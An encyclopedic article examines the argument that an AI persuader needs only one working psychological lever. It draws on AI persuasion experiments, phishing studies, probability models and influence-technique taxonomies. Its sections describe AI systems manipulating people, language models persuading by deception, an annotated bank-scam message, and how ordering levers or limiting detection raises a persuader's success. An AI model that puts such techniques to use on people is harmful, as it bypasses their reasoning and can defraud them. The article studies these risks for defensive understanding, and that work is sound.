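# Human cognitive biases and AI persuaders: the argument that one weakness is enough

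## The argument that one human weakness is enough

The single-flaw argument is the claim that a capable artificial intelligence (AI) persuader has a built-in advantage over human minds, because it needs only one lever that works on a person, while the person has to guard against every lever. A lever is any feature of a person or situation that a persuader can use to change what the person believes or does, such as fear, tiredness, loyalty to a group, trust in experts, or a wish to be polite. The argument comes mainly from people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It resembles a familiar argument in computer security, where an intruder needs only one way in and the defender has to close them all.

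*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday example of this pattern. Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his reasons have not persuaded her. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will disapprove, play on something she fears, nag her, or threaten to sulk. The full list has ten tactics. If nine of them fail but the nagging wears her down, Irving still gets what he wanted. This outcome depends on Tonya not walking away and on Irving being able to keep trying because he loses little by trying again.

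Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the argument more pressing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople, elite competitive debaters or professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. Software can also hold many conversations at once, and its operator can record which approaches succeed. None of this shows that one weakness is enough, since a persuader may win by having better arguments.

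### The five premises

The conclusion rests on five premises.

1. **Many distinct levers exist.** Two levers are distinct only if resistance to one does not bring resistance to the other. A person who distrusts all unexpected callers has dealt with flattery, urgency and false authority in one go, at least on the telephone.
2. **For almost anyone, at least one lever works well enough to matter.** This is a claim about individuals. A fraudster who writes to a million people can manage with much less, namely a lever that works on somebody.
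3. **The persuader can find that lever.** It has to do so before the target loses interest, grows suspicious or asks a friend for advice.
4. **One working lever suffices for the harmful result.** A single moment of panic may be enough to make someone read out a password. Joining a political movement usually takes many decisions over weeks, with other people watching.
5. **The defender must guard each lever separately.** If one habit, such as sleeping on every large purchase, blunts many levers together, the defender's task shrinks.

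Someone can accept several of these claims and still reject the conclusion. For example, they can believe that everybody has a weak spot but doubt that a chatbot could find it in ten minutes. The argument also involves both probability (how quickly many small chances add up to a near certainty) and human decision-making (whether a mind fails as soon as one part of it fails).

### Where the argument comes from

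Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that doesn't try to do what its users want) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of influence. If it holds, and humans start with 99% of the world's resources, they can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

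Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, two of which concern persuasion. Under the heading "persuasion as fragility", he considered an aligned AI that takes its goals from whatever a man named Paul wants. An opponent can redirect the AI by changing what Paul wants, without attacking the AI or killing Paul. Humans who are easy to manipulate therefore give opponents another way to attack their side. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. This would guard against every kind of manipulation at once, which counts against the premise that each weakness needs its own defense. However, Christiano thought that while people may accept physical isolation from a danger, they would lose far more by cutting themselves off from other humans.

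"Asymmetric persuasion" is the possibility that some values are easier to sell than others. A simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win converts more easily than a subtle set of values, and people with the subtle values could not copy the strategy. Christiano, who credited the forum writer Wei Dai with emphasising this problem, ranked it above fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He also imagined a brute-force search for an argument that would convert someone to such an ideology, and said that a successful conversion would not reassure him. The search is an early form of the premise that a persuader can find an approach that works on its target. Even so, he concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption, though not really true, is close enough to act on.

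A related argument from the same circle gives a reason to expect attack to be easier than defence. An attacking system can measure its success, because the target either accepts the new value or does not. A defending system has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to specify that difference for a machine. Critics answered that people's slow, explicit reasoning can catch what their quick judgements miss. Proponents replied that both kinds of thinking can err in the same direction, and that a safeguard that works against human manipulators may fail under much heavier optimisation.

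By 2020 the discussion had moved on to persuasion tools that people could build well before AI matched human abilities in general: programs that analyse an audience, feeds that choose a person's news, chatbots, and coaches that advise a speaker what to say next. The main worry was that a system with records of millions of conversations might be able to use persuasion strategies that work only after long tuning to a particular kind of target. No human persuader has enough conversations to do that tuning. The accompanying forecast was fairly mild, with the tools progressing slowly, defences improving, and societies becoming somewhat worse at reasoning together.

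*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a LessWrong post by a writer who signs as trevor (2023), made the bolder claim that human minds have "zero days". In computer security, these are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. The post argued that minds have such flaws because evolution assembled the brain piecemeal for an environment that people no longer live in. Social media companies observe billions of people and run algorithms that test many options and shift towards whichever gets results. The post argued that such an algorithm will keep going until something works. It also asserted that at least one technique already works on everyone who has not heard of it, however intelligent they are. The post supported these claims with reasoning about brains, data and incentives, but gave no measurements of effects on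 people's beliefs.

One critic objected to the comparison with software, arguing that a new flaw is valuable to a hacker because repairs soon reduce the number of vulnerable machines. People receive no such repairs, so the methods of demagogues, cult leaders and pyramid sellers still work after a century of exposure. The critic was no less alarmed than trevor, but thought the useful question was whether AI could carry out known techniques on a large scale. Another reader doubted that any company or government had extraordinary powers of persuasion, since Google's and Facebook's attempts at influence so often looked clumsy. trevor answered that users see mainly the clumsy attempts, because these make them feel safe and keep them on the platform. That answer weakens the hypothesis, because if users would see clumsy attempts even when hidden ones were succeeding, it is hard to say what evidence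 could count against it.

In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) defines cognitive security as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. He points to language models that persuade as well as humans on political issues, reports of delusions after long chatbot conversations, and a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. Scammers imitated Arup's chief financial officer and other staff on a video call, and a finance employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transactions. The fraud fits the premise that one weakness is enough, because deceiving one employee was sufficient. But the delusions grew out of extended contact, and the political findings concern modest changes of opinion.

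The software comparison has also appeared in the press. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a coalition of organisations exists to protect software from AI-driven threats. Vincent Ginis, a professor in Brussels and at Harvard, and Sam Klein, a co-founder of Public AI, called for a similar initiative to protect minds, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB professor Vincent Ginis in De Standaard*.

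*Risks from AI persuasion* raises an objection that, like trevor's claim, starts from evolution. Ancestors who changed important behaviour after a brief talk with an untrustworthy stranger would have fared badly, so such conversations should rarely change what people do today. Time spent with friends and partners probably influences them more. If so, the AI systems to watch are companions, tutors and therapists, which could have a large effect without superhuman skill.

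### Persuasion, manipulation and levers

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's weighing of reasons, for instance by deceit or pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes much the same distinction. In what it calls rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

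Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Moti Gorin's account suits the single-flaw argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as describing manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The target may still be thinking perfectly well, but the manipulator chooses the message for its effect, whether or not it gives the target a good reason. Irving could therefore manipulate Tonya with a true statement, if he would have used a false one just as readily. A system that tries message after message and keeps whichever one moves the target looks similar, although it is debatable whether software does anything deliberately.

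The standard difficulty with Gorin's account is that it does not specify which kind of "reasons" a manipulator ignores. They could be moral reasons, self-interested reasons, or reasons that only seem good to the person who has them. Rival accounts also have problems. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but Tonya would almost certainly notice Irving's nagging. Others define it as trickery, which also leaves out nagging and peer pressure. Still others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion.

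"Lever" is a broader term than "weakness". It covers any feature of a person that a message can use, including a readiness to change one's mind when shown good evidence, which nobody should want to lose.

### What it means for a lever to work

Researchers report persuasion in two main units. One is the percentage-point shift, which is the difference between two groups' scores on a scale from 0 to 100, or between the shares of each group who agree or act. If 30 of 100 people in a control group sign a petition and 50 of 100 sign after talking to a chatbot, the shift is 20 percentage points.

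A shift measured in standard deviations compares the change with how widely people's answers vary. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 out of 100 in the control group and 55 among those who talked to the chatbot. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 25 points, the shift is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same change would be a shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

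Both units describe groups, and a shift in a group's average answer is the weakest sense in which a lever can "work". The 5-point rise could come from a hundred people who each moved by 5 points, or from ten who moved by 50 while the other ninety did not move. The single-flaw argument depends on a stronger sense, in which a lever changes a particular person's mind, and the average alone is not enough to tell how often that happened.

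In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for about seven minutes on average. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. Support for the petition rose by just 0.15 standardised units. If the conversations put nobody off signing, they changed the decision of roughly one person in five. That is a large effect for a short chat, but it is far from a method that works on almost anyone.

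The effects on support and on signing were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the gains in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mostly among those who did not. Much of the apparent persuasion in the signing figures was therefore the AI getting sympathisers to act.

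The choice of strategy made less difference to signing than one might expect from the single-flaw argument. All eight strategies worked, with effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and the most effective one let the model draw on all the others. The team suspects that getting people to engage at all is the harder problem for a persuader, which their study solved by paying participants.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured beliefs and actions separately, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They counted how often the model used manipulative cues and found that a higher count did not consistently predict success, so the number of cues an AI uses is a poor guide to how many of them work.

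The same persuader can still be better at changing both attitudes and actions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI outperformed professional canvassers both at changing attitudes and at raising donations of real money, and one of its methods was to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. However, a small donation and a signature are both minor commitments, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether their results would carry over to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

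## How the odds add up when one success is enough

Under the single-flaw argument, a persuader can succeed with weak techniques, such as ones that each move only one person in ten, if it has many of them. It can try them in turn, and it needs only one to work.

Suppose a persuader has n levers, and lever i works with probability pᵢ. Suppose also that the levers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chances of the others. The persuader fails only if every lever fails, so the chance of at least one success is

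1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

With ten levers that each work 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The persuader therefore succeeds about 65% of the time. With thirty such levers, it succeeds about 96% of the time.

By this formula, defending against one lever at a time looks hopeless. A person who becomes immune to one of the ten levers lowers the persuader's overall chance of success only from 65% to 61%. To hold a persuader with thirty levers to a 10% chance overall, the person would have to reduce each lever's chance of working to about 0.35%. A habit that halves each of the ten levers' chances of working would lower the overall chance from 65% to 40%.

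These results depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If they aren't, the formula still holds as long as each p is the chance that a lever works after all the earlier ones have failed. If that chance stays steady, enough attempts make success nearly certain. If it falls quickly, extra levers soon add almost nothing to the overall chance of success. The chance for each lever can fall because people who resist one lever tend to resist the rest, because the target breaks off contact, or because a failed attempt puts the target on guard.

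### When the same people resist everything

If 10% of people yield to every lever and everyone else yields to none, each lever still works on 10% of people, so an experiment on any single lever would give the same result as before. But ten levers, or a thousand, would still work on only that 10%.

A milder overlap slows the persuader but doesn't stop it. If half of all people have an 18% chance of yielding to each lever and the other half have a 2% chance, the average is still 10%. At least one of ten levers then works on 52% of people, and at least one of thirty works on 73%. Later levers add less because the early ones have already persuaded most of the people who yield easily.

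Simulated phishing tests this directly, because an employer can send the same people a series of deceptive emails and count who clicks. Lain and colleagues, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight such emails over 15 months. The average email fooled 5.67% of them. About 37% of employees would have clicked at least once if clicks were independent, and fewer than 6% if the same people had fallen for every email. The actual share was 32.1%. Part of the gap between 37% and 32.1% arises because a third of the employees saw the emails without any warning attached and clicked nearly three times as often as the others. Applying the formula to each group separately lowers the prediction to about 35%.

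Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, found a similar pattern among nearly 20,000 staff at a Californian healthcare organisation. A lure about an email password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. If falling for one lure had no bearing on falling for another, about 65% would have clicked by then. If the weaker lures fooled only people whom the strongest one also fooled, the figure would be about 31%.

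In both workplaces, the simple formula gave odds that were slightly too high. But clicking a link is a small decision, and people may be more consistent about larger ones.

Research on cognitive biases also suggests that people prone to one bias are not much more likely to be prone to others. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reviewed studies that tested the same people for several biases and found low correlations, with no sign of a general susceptibility. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones et al., 2023) likewise found that most of the ten biases it measured were largely unrelated. However, many of these tests are noisy, which makes traits look less related than they are. Berthet cites combined scores with reliabilities between 0.23 and 0.48, where 1 would mean perfect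 consistency. A persuader would also have to turn a bias into a message that works.

### When a failed attempt ends the contact

The basic formula lets the persuader use every lever. Real targets hang up, block the sender or ask a friend. Suppose that each failed attempt ends the contact with probability q, and that the levers are otherwise independent and equally strong. Call the persuader's overall chance S. The first attempt works with probability p. If it fails and the contact survives, the persuader is back where it started, with chance S again. So

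S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives S = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p) and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the contact (q), the persuader's overall chance of success (S) is 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or 18%, even with an unlimited supply of biases to exploit. The contact lasts fewer than two attempts on average, so the persuader rarely gets to try a third bias. The result depends on how large q is compared with p. If q drops to 10%, S rises to 53%, and if q drops to 1%, S rises to 92%.

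The phishing studies leave this effect out, because the employers kept sending emails whatever the staff did, but they give a rough idea of how large q might be. Lain and colleagues studied a company that gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Office workers who used computers daily reported 22% of the simulated emails, while staff who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%. If every report had ended the contact, and both groups had clicked at the average rate, an endless series of emails would have fooled about 21% of the office workers and 44% of the others.

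Detection can also protect people who haven't noticed the attack. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people in a company receive the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 will report it, with at least one report very likely in the first five minutes. One report can be enough for the defenders to succeed if somebody acts on it.

Persuasion experiments usually cannot measure q because their participants, like those in the petition experiments, are paid and so have a reason to stay that ordinary targets lack.

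### When one attempt spoils the next

A target who stays may still become harder to persuade. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that restrictions on people's freedom produce reactance, which *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes as an urge to regain the threatened freedom. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) explain in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that pressure can therefore make people do less of what a message encourages, even when the advice is in their interest. A persuader who begins with pressure may have to overcome this resistance before trying anything else.

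The measured effects of reactance are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and reports a correlation of 0.20 between controlling language and reactance. The correlation between anger and persuasion was −0.23, so anger accounts for about 5% of the variation in how persuaded people were. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found results that broadly fit reactance theory but varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. A persuader can also avoid some reactance by writing "consider" instead of "must".

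Suspicion may be a bigger obstacle, because it can spread to levers the persuader has not yet tried. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. A compliment means something different to a customer who recognises it as a sales technique. Fransen and colleagues add that people may generalise from one such experience to a belief that all advertising is untruthful. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that in most studies this knowledge increases resistance and lowers people's opinion of what marketers do, although the findings vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers and found that labels disclosing sponsored content reduced credibility and increased resistance.

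Two persuasion tactics can also work less well together than either does alone. Influence at Work, a consultancy, describes an experiment in which a charity appeal gave people two selfish reasons to donate, two altruistic reasons, or all four. People who saw all four were much less willing to give than those who saw two, because they could tell someone was trying to influence them. In four studies, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (*"Top 10" reasons*, 2014) found that adding mildly strong reasons to strong ones weakened appeals to stop smoking, vote or exercise.

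Using more arguments or tactics is not always worse, however. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014), Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson say that three positive claims work best when the audience knows the source wants to persuade, since a fourth makes people sceptical of them all. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced that pattern only among consumers who did not form mental images while reading an advertisement. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes mock jurors who read one, four or seven arguments from each side and found a side more convincing the more arguments it gave. Letting the AI use every strategy also worked best in the petition experiments, and repetition can help, as Irving's nagging did with Tonya.

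The evidence suggests that being caught out doesn't make people much warier. Ho and colleagues report that, among the healthcare staff, those trained after clicking on a simulated phishing email had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points below that of the untrained group. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the half of the workforce assigned to such training clicked more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087. Warnings on the emails themselves cut clicks by about two thirds. Recognising a trick seems to protect people mainly while they are looking at it, so a persuader who changes the story each time may lose little from earlier failures.

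### Which assumption matters most

The table compares the corrections, using levers that each work on 10% of people when tried first.

| Assumption | 10 levers | 30 levers | Unlimited levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers are independent | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Half of people yield at 18%, half at 2% | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| The same tenth of people yield to everything | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each failure ends the contact with probability 10% | 46% | 53% | 53% |
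| Each failure ends the contact with probability 50% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Each failure cuts the next lever's chance by a tenth | 49% | 63% | 64% |
| Each failure halves the next lever's chance | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Complete overlap would weaken the argument most, but the phishing results show far less than that. Interference could matter as much as detection, though the studies disagree even about its direction. Detection is therefore probably the most important assumption, because targets can often stop engaging and even a moderate q keeps the maximum chance of success low.

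Each quantity needs a different kind of evidence. A trial with a control group can estimate p for a single lever. Measuring overlap requires trying several levers on the same people, as the phishing studies did. To estimate q, researchers would need to record when unpaid targets leave, block the persuader, report it or ask someone for advice. To measure interference, they could randomise the order of the levers and compare how well each one works when used first and when used after another has failed.

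### What an AI persuader changes

Easy retries increase n, which helps the persuader a great deal if the target stays but hardly at all if the target leaves. Patience may matter more because it can lower q. A person who receives one odd message a month is less likely to connect the messages than someone who receives ten in an afternoon.

A persuader with many identities can start again after the target blocks one. If one contact succeeds 18% of the time, at least one of five unconnected identities will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 86% of the time. But this calculation applies the at-least-one formula to identities instead of levers, so it again assumes independence. That assumption fails for someone who ignores all strangers, because they will ignore the tenth as readily as the first.

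A persuader with memory can try its best lever first. Suppose one lever has a 30% chance of working on a particular person, nine others have a 5% chance each, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the contact. Starting with the strong lever gives a 33% chance of success, while leaving it until last gives less than 10%. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) supports careful selection with experiments in which choosing the single correct strategy for a person worked best. An AI benefits only if it identifies the best lever before it runs out of chances.

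None of these advantages makes a resistant person susceptible or forces anyone to keep talking. Defenders can also keep records. In the last five months of the study by Lain and colleagues, employees sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails, and matching similar messages to those reports uncovered 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. An AI that writes a different message for every target would make that matching harder.

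## What counts as a separate lever and how many there are

A persuader's odds depend partly on how many separate levers exist. Published lists of influence techniques have from six to 281 entries, but nearly all of these lists count things that persuaders do. The premise that many distinct levers exist is about how many things people have to resist separately, and that number may be very different.

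### The main lists, from shortest to longest

The best-known short list comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. For *Influence* he spent three years undercover, answering newspaper advertisements for sales trainees and getting inside advertising, public-relations and fund-raising agencies. He met thousands of tactics but concluded that most of them rest on six principles:

- reciprocity, the duty to return favours;
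- consistency with earlier commitments;
- social proof, or following what other people do;
- liking;
- authority; and
- scarcity.

Rhoads and Cialdini, in *The Business of Influence*, defend this way of looking for principles. People who earn their living by getting others to say yes must drop methods that fail, or they go out of business, and they teach their trainees the methods that work. The methods that survive should therefore point to the strongest influences on compliance. Cialdini later added a seventh principle, unity, the pull of a shared identity.

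The sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published 16 tactics in 1967, starting from a theory of the sources of one person's power over another, such as the ability to reward or punish. Harri Oinas-Kukkonen and Marja Harjumaa later drew up design principles for persuasive systems. These principles are features that a developer can build into software, such as reminders and praise.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, sort 42 techniques into seven broader strategies. They screened 2,129 records, drew on 34 articles, and kept techniques that appeared in several kinds of conversation. They made a new list because they knew of no universally accepted one. In 1994, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole had tried to merge the existing lists. According to the website Changing Minds, they found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature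 and reduced them to 64.

Health researchers have longer lists, which they use to describe programmes that help people stop smoking or exercise more. For *The behavior change technique taxonomy (v1) of 93 hierarchically clustered techniques* (2013), 14 experts rated 124 techniques from six earlier systems and another 18 sorted them by similarity. The result was 93 techniques in 16 groups. Its successor, *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology* (Marques, Wright and colleagues, 2023), has 281. Many of the entries, such as setting a goal, are things people might gladly do for themselves.

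Kelton Rhoads, Cialdini's co-author, has his own list of more than a hundred tactics. Popular lists of cognitive biases are also long, though there seems to be no agreed total. Intense Minimalism's blog post *The six fundamental beliefs behind biases* puts the number in the hundreds.

The choice of list would make a large difference to the single-flaw argument. If each of Cialdini's original six principles worked independently on 10% of people, a persuader who could try all six would succeed with about 47% of them. With 93 independent techniques of the same strength, the persuader would succeed with almost everyone.

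### Why the counts differ

Cialdini lists six principles of influence, while Rhoads lists a hundred or more tactics. *Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance* (Kaptein and Duplinsky, 2013) explains that Cialdini groups appeals that work through a similar psychological mechanism and Rhoads names each kind of attempt separately. The different counts don't necessarily mean that Cialdini and Rhoads disagree about how people work, and they wrote *The Business of Influence* together.

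Other lists separate tactics by their wording. The KFUPM university handout *Marwell & Schmitt's 16 Compliance-Gaining Strategies* defines a promise as "do this and I will reward you" and a threat as "fail to do this and I will punish you". A manager who ties a bonus to a weekend shift could phrase the offer either way. The handout also lists positive and negative versions of expertise, in which the speaker predicts that things will go well if the listener complies or badly if the listener refuses.

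Some lists mix different kinds of entry. CREST's *A-Z of influence tactics and topics* includes a tactic (answering objections before the target raises them), part of the situation (physical distance between people) and a social norm (reciprocity). A persuader could use all three in one sentence spoken at close range, so counting the entries doesn't give the number of levers.

In an article subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion", Kellermann and Cole argued that the lists overlap and lack a common principle for deciding where one strategy ends and the next begins. Without such a principle, a list can grow because somebody discovers a new form of influence or describes an old one in finer detail.

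The health researchers define a technique as the smallest observable, replicable part of a programme that could change behaviour on its own. Even with this rule, their list tripled in about a decade. In the first round of revision, Marques and colleagues added 27 techniques and split 19 existing ones into two or more. They expect further growth and say that no such system is ever "finished". Researchers who used the new list to label descriptions of programmes agreed well, with scores of about 0.8 where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that trained readers can tell the techniques apart on paper, but not that a person who resists one would still yield to a similar one.

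Statistical analysis can also shorten a list. Muir and colleagues describe work by the psychologist David Buss, who reduced 82 acts of influence in close relationships to 12 factors by looking for acts that go together. This is closer to what the premise needs, but Buss's factors group acts that the same people tend to use, and the single-flaw argument needs the same analysis of the people being influenced.

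Grouping by mechanism can also make the count too low. Cialdini's principle of reciprocity covers both free gifts and concessions, in which someone asks for a lot, is refused, and then asks for less. Cialdini once turned down a Boy Scout who was selling circus tickets at $5 each. The boy offered him chocolate bars at $1 instead, and Cialdini bought two, although he doesn't like chocolate bars. Someone who has learned to refuse free samples could easily fall for this because it involves no gift, so for that person reciprocity contains at least two levers.

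The count may also vary with culture. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey that asked Citibank employees in four countries about helping a colleague with a task. Americans felt obliged if they owed the colleague a favour, and Chinese employees if the colleague had ties to their own unit, especially to someone senior in it. Spanish employees considered whether the colleague was connected to their friends, and German employees considered the official rules. All four kinds of obligation probably exist in all four countries, but with different strengths. The British Psychological Society's *Influence in the workplace* asks for support from many countries for a newer set of principles, but a list limited to principles with such support is likely to miss levers that work mainly in one place.

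### One scam message, several counts

Consider an invented text message:

"This is Daniel from your bank's fraud team. Someone is trying to take £2,400 from your account. I have blocked the first payment for you. Most customers in your position have already moved their money to a safe account. Yours is reserved for the next 20 minutes. Please transfer your savings now."

The table labels each part with Cialdini's principles and with the techniques of Muir and colleagues.

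| Part of the message | Cialdini | Muir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel works for the fraud team | Authority | Refer to credentials |
| Someone is trying to take £2,400 | None | Make a claim |
| He has blocked the first payment | Reciprocity | Be friendly and helpful; make the receiver feel indebted |
| Most customers have moved their money | Social proof | Refer to social norms |
| The account is reserved for 20 minutes | Scarcity | Remind of scarcity |
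| Please transfer your savings now | None | Make a request |

The message uses four of the levers on Cialdini's list and seven of the techniques on Muir and colleagues' list. Those seven techniques belong to five broader strategies. Neither list has a separate entry for fear, which probably accounts for much of the message's effect. Muir and colleagues list guilt and anger by name, but their nearest label for fear is "emotional plea". Adding that label brings the count to eight techniques and six strategies.

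Now suppose the customer never acts on such messages and always rings the number on the bank card. This habit defeats every part of the message, so for this customer the message contains one lever. Another customer might know only that banks don't set 20-minute deadlines. That knowledge protects against the scarcity, but the customer might still trust Daniel if he sent the same message without a deadline. The number of levers in a message therefore depends on the reader's defences as well as the text.

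### Whether many biases are really one

Some psychologists suspect that the long lists of biases are repetitive. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that 17 biases come from six basic beliefs combined with a general tendency, usually called confirmation bias, to process information in ways that fit existing beliefs. This tendency affects what people notice, how they judge it, what they remember and what they look for next, even when they have no stake in the answer.

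One of the six beliefs is "I make correct assessments of the world". When supporters of two rival parties watch the same balanced news report, each side takes its own view to be accurate, so each thinks the report favours the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media bias. The same belief could produce the bias blind spot, in which people think that bias mainly affects others. If my judgements are correct, the people who disagree with me must be the biased ones. The remaining beliefs are that one's own experience is a reasonable reference point, that one is good, that one's group is a reasonable reference point, that one's group is good, and that people's characters explain what happens more than their circumstances do.

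Replacing 17 independent levers with six would cut a persuader's chance of success from 83% to 47%, if each lever worked 10% of the time. But Oeberst and Imhoff offer their framework for discussion and accept that other factors may contribute to each bias. Their 17 biases mostly concern how people judge themselves, their groups and one another. They don't include loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains), which matters in selling insurance and in scams like Daniel's. The proposal therefore can't be extended to hundreds of biases.

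The proposal can be reconciled with Berthet's finding that people who are prone to one bias are not much more likely to be prone to others. If nearly everyone favours information that fits their beliefs, that tendency will do little to explain why people differ. The differences could come from how strongly each person holds each belief. For example, someone may be modest about their own abilities but very proud of their country. So even if biases share a mechanism, a person who resists one may not resist another.

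Dan Simon and Stephen Read have a rival theory, in which the mind adjusts beliefs and evidence until they fit together. Strong beliefs, emotions and goals can all pull this process in their direction. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, find the two theories compatible and warn against the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names. They suggest that confirmation bias is the special case in which a belief changes how someone reads the evidence but the evidence doesn't change the belief. They expect this mainly when the belief is strong, or when the situation suggests a belief and nothing contradicts it, but say these predictions still need systematic tests.

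Simon and Read's theory would blur some of the usual distinctions between levers, because a frightening message and an appeal to an existing belief could work through the same process. But the persuader could still choose between them, and a person might guard against one and not the other.

### The five families in the argument

People who make the single-flaw argument often mention emotion, bias, social proof, fatigue and identity. These are five different kinds of thing.

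A message can evoke emotions, and different emotions motivate different actions. Fear makes people want to escape danger, while guilt makes them want to repair harm. A person who stays calm under threats may still find it hard to disappoint a friend, so emotion probably contains several levers.

A bias is a pattern of errors in judgement. A persuader who knows about a bias still has to work out what to say. Biases also overlap with the other families, since favouring one's own group is both a bias and a matter of identity.

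Social proof is information about what other people think or do, and it is often useful. A crowded restaurant may be better than the empty one next door. But people also follow others because they want to fit in, and someone who discounts popularity as evidence may still give in to avoid standing out. On a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion, British participants in the study by Muir and colleagues gave references to group opinion an average of 3.4 and peer pressure 4.9.

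Fatigue is a condition of the target that rarely persuades anyone by itself, but it can make people check less and so make other levers work better. Nagging is a partial exception, because the target may give in just to make it stop. A persuader with ten independent levers that each work 10% of the time has a 65% overall chance of success. An eleventh lever of the same strength would raise this to 69%. If tiredness instead raised each lever's chance from 10% to 15%, the overall chance would be 80%. Counting fatigue as one more lever can therefore understate its importance.

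Identity works in several ways. A shared background can make a speaker seem trustworthy, fear of exclusion can make people conform, and group loyalty affects how people judge evidence about their own side. Identity and social proof are hard to separate when a social-proof appeal cites members of the target's own group.

The five families contain more than five levers, but the families overlap, and fatigue mostly strengthens the other levers. This doesn't support a count in the hundreds, though the argument doesn't depend on one. Even six weak levers would give a persuader a nearly even chance of success if they were independent and the target stayed long enough for the persuader to try them all.

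### Could an AI find a lever that is on no list?

A persuader that used only familiar techniques would face defences that people have had a long time to develop. trevor's claim that human minds have "zero days" is more worrying because it implies that an AI could find levers no human has noticed.

Muir and colleagues provide some evidence that existing lists cover what human persuaders say. Two members of the team labelled transcripts of an online grooming conversation, several negotiations and several charity appeals, and their categories covered everything the persuaders said. But they also used these categories to label a conversation in which nobody was trying to persuade anyone. Labels such as "make a claim" and "express opinion" fit much of ordinary speech, so an AI could use a new lever and still produce sentences that match the list.

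Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, looked for strategies in 3,360 arguments, 840 from each of four families of language models (Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek). The prompts allowed the models to use deception. Two people and three language models then named the main deceptive pattern in each argument, and no model family analysed its own writing. Experts merged these labels into 79 candidate strategies.

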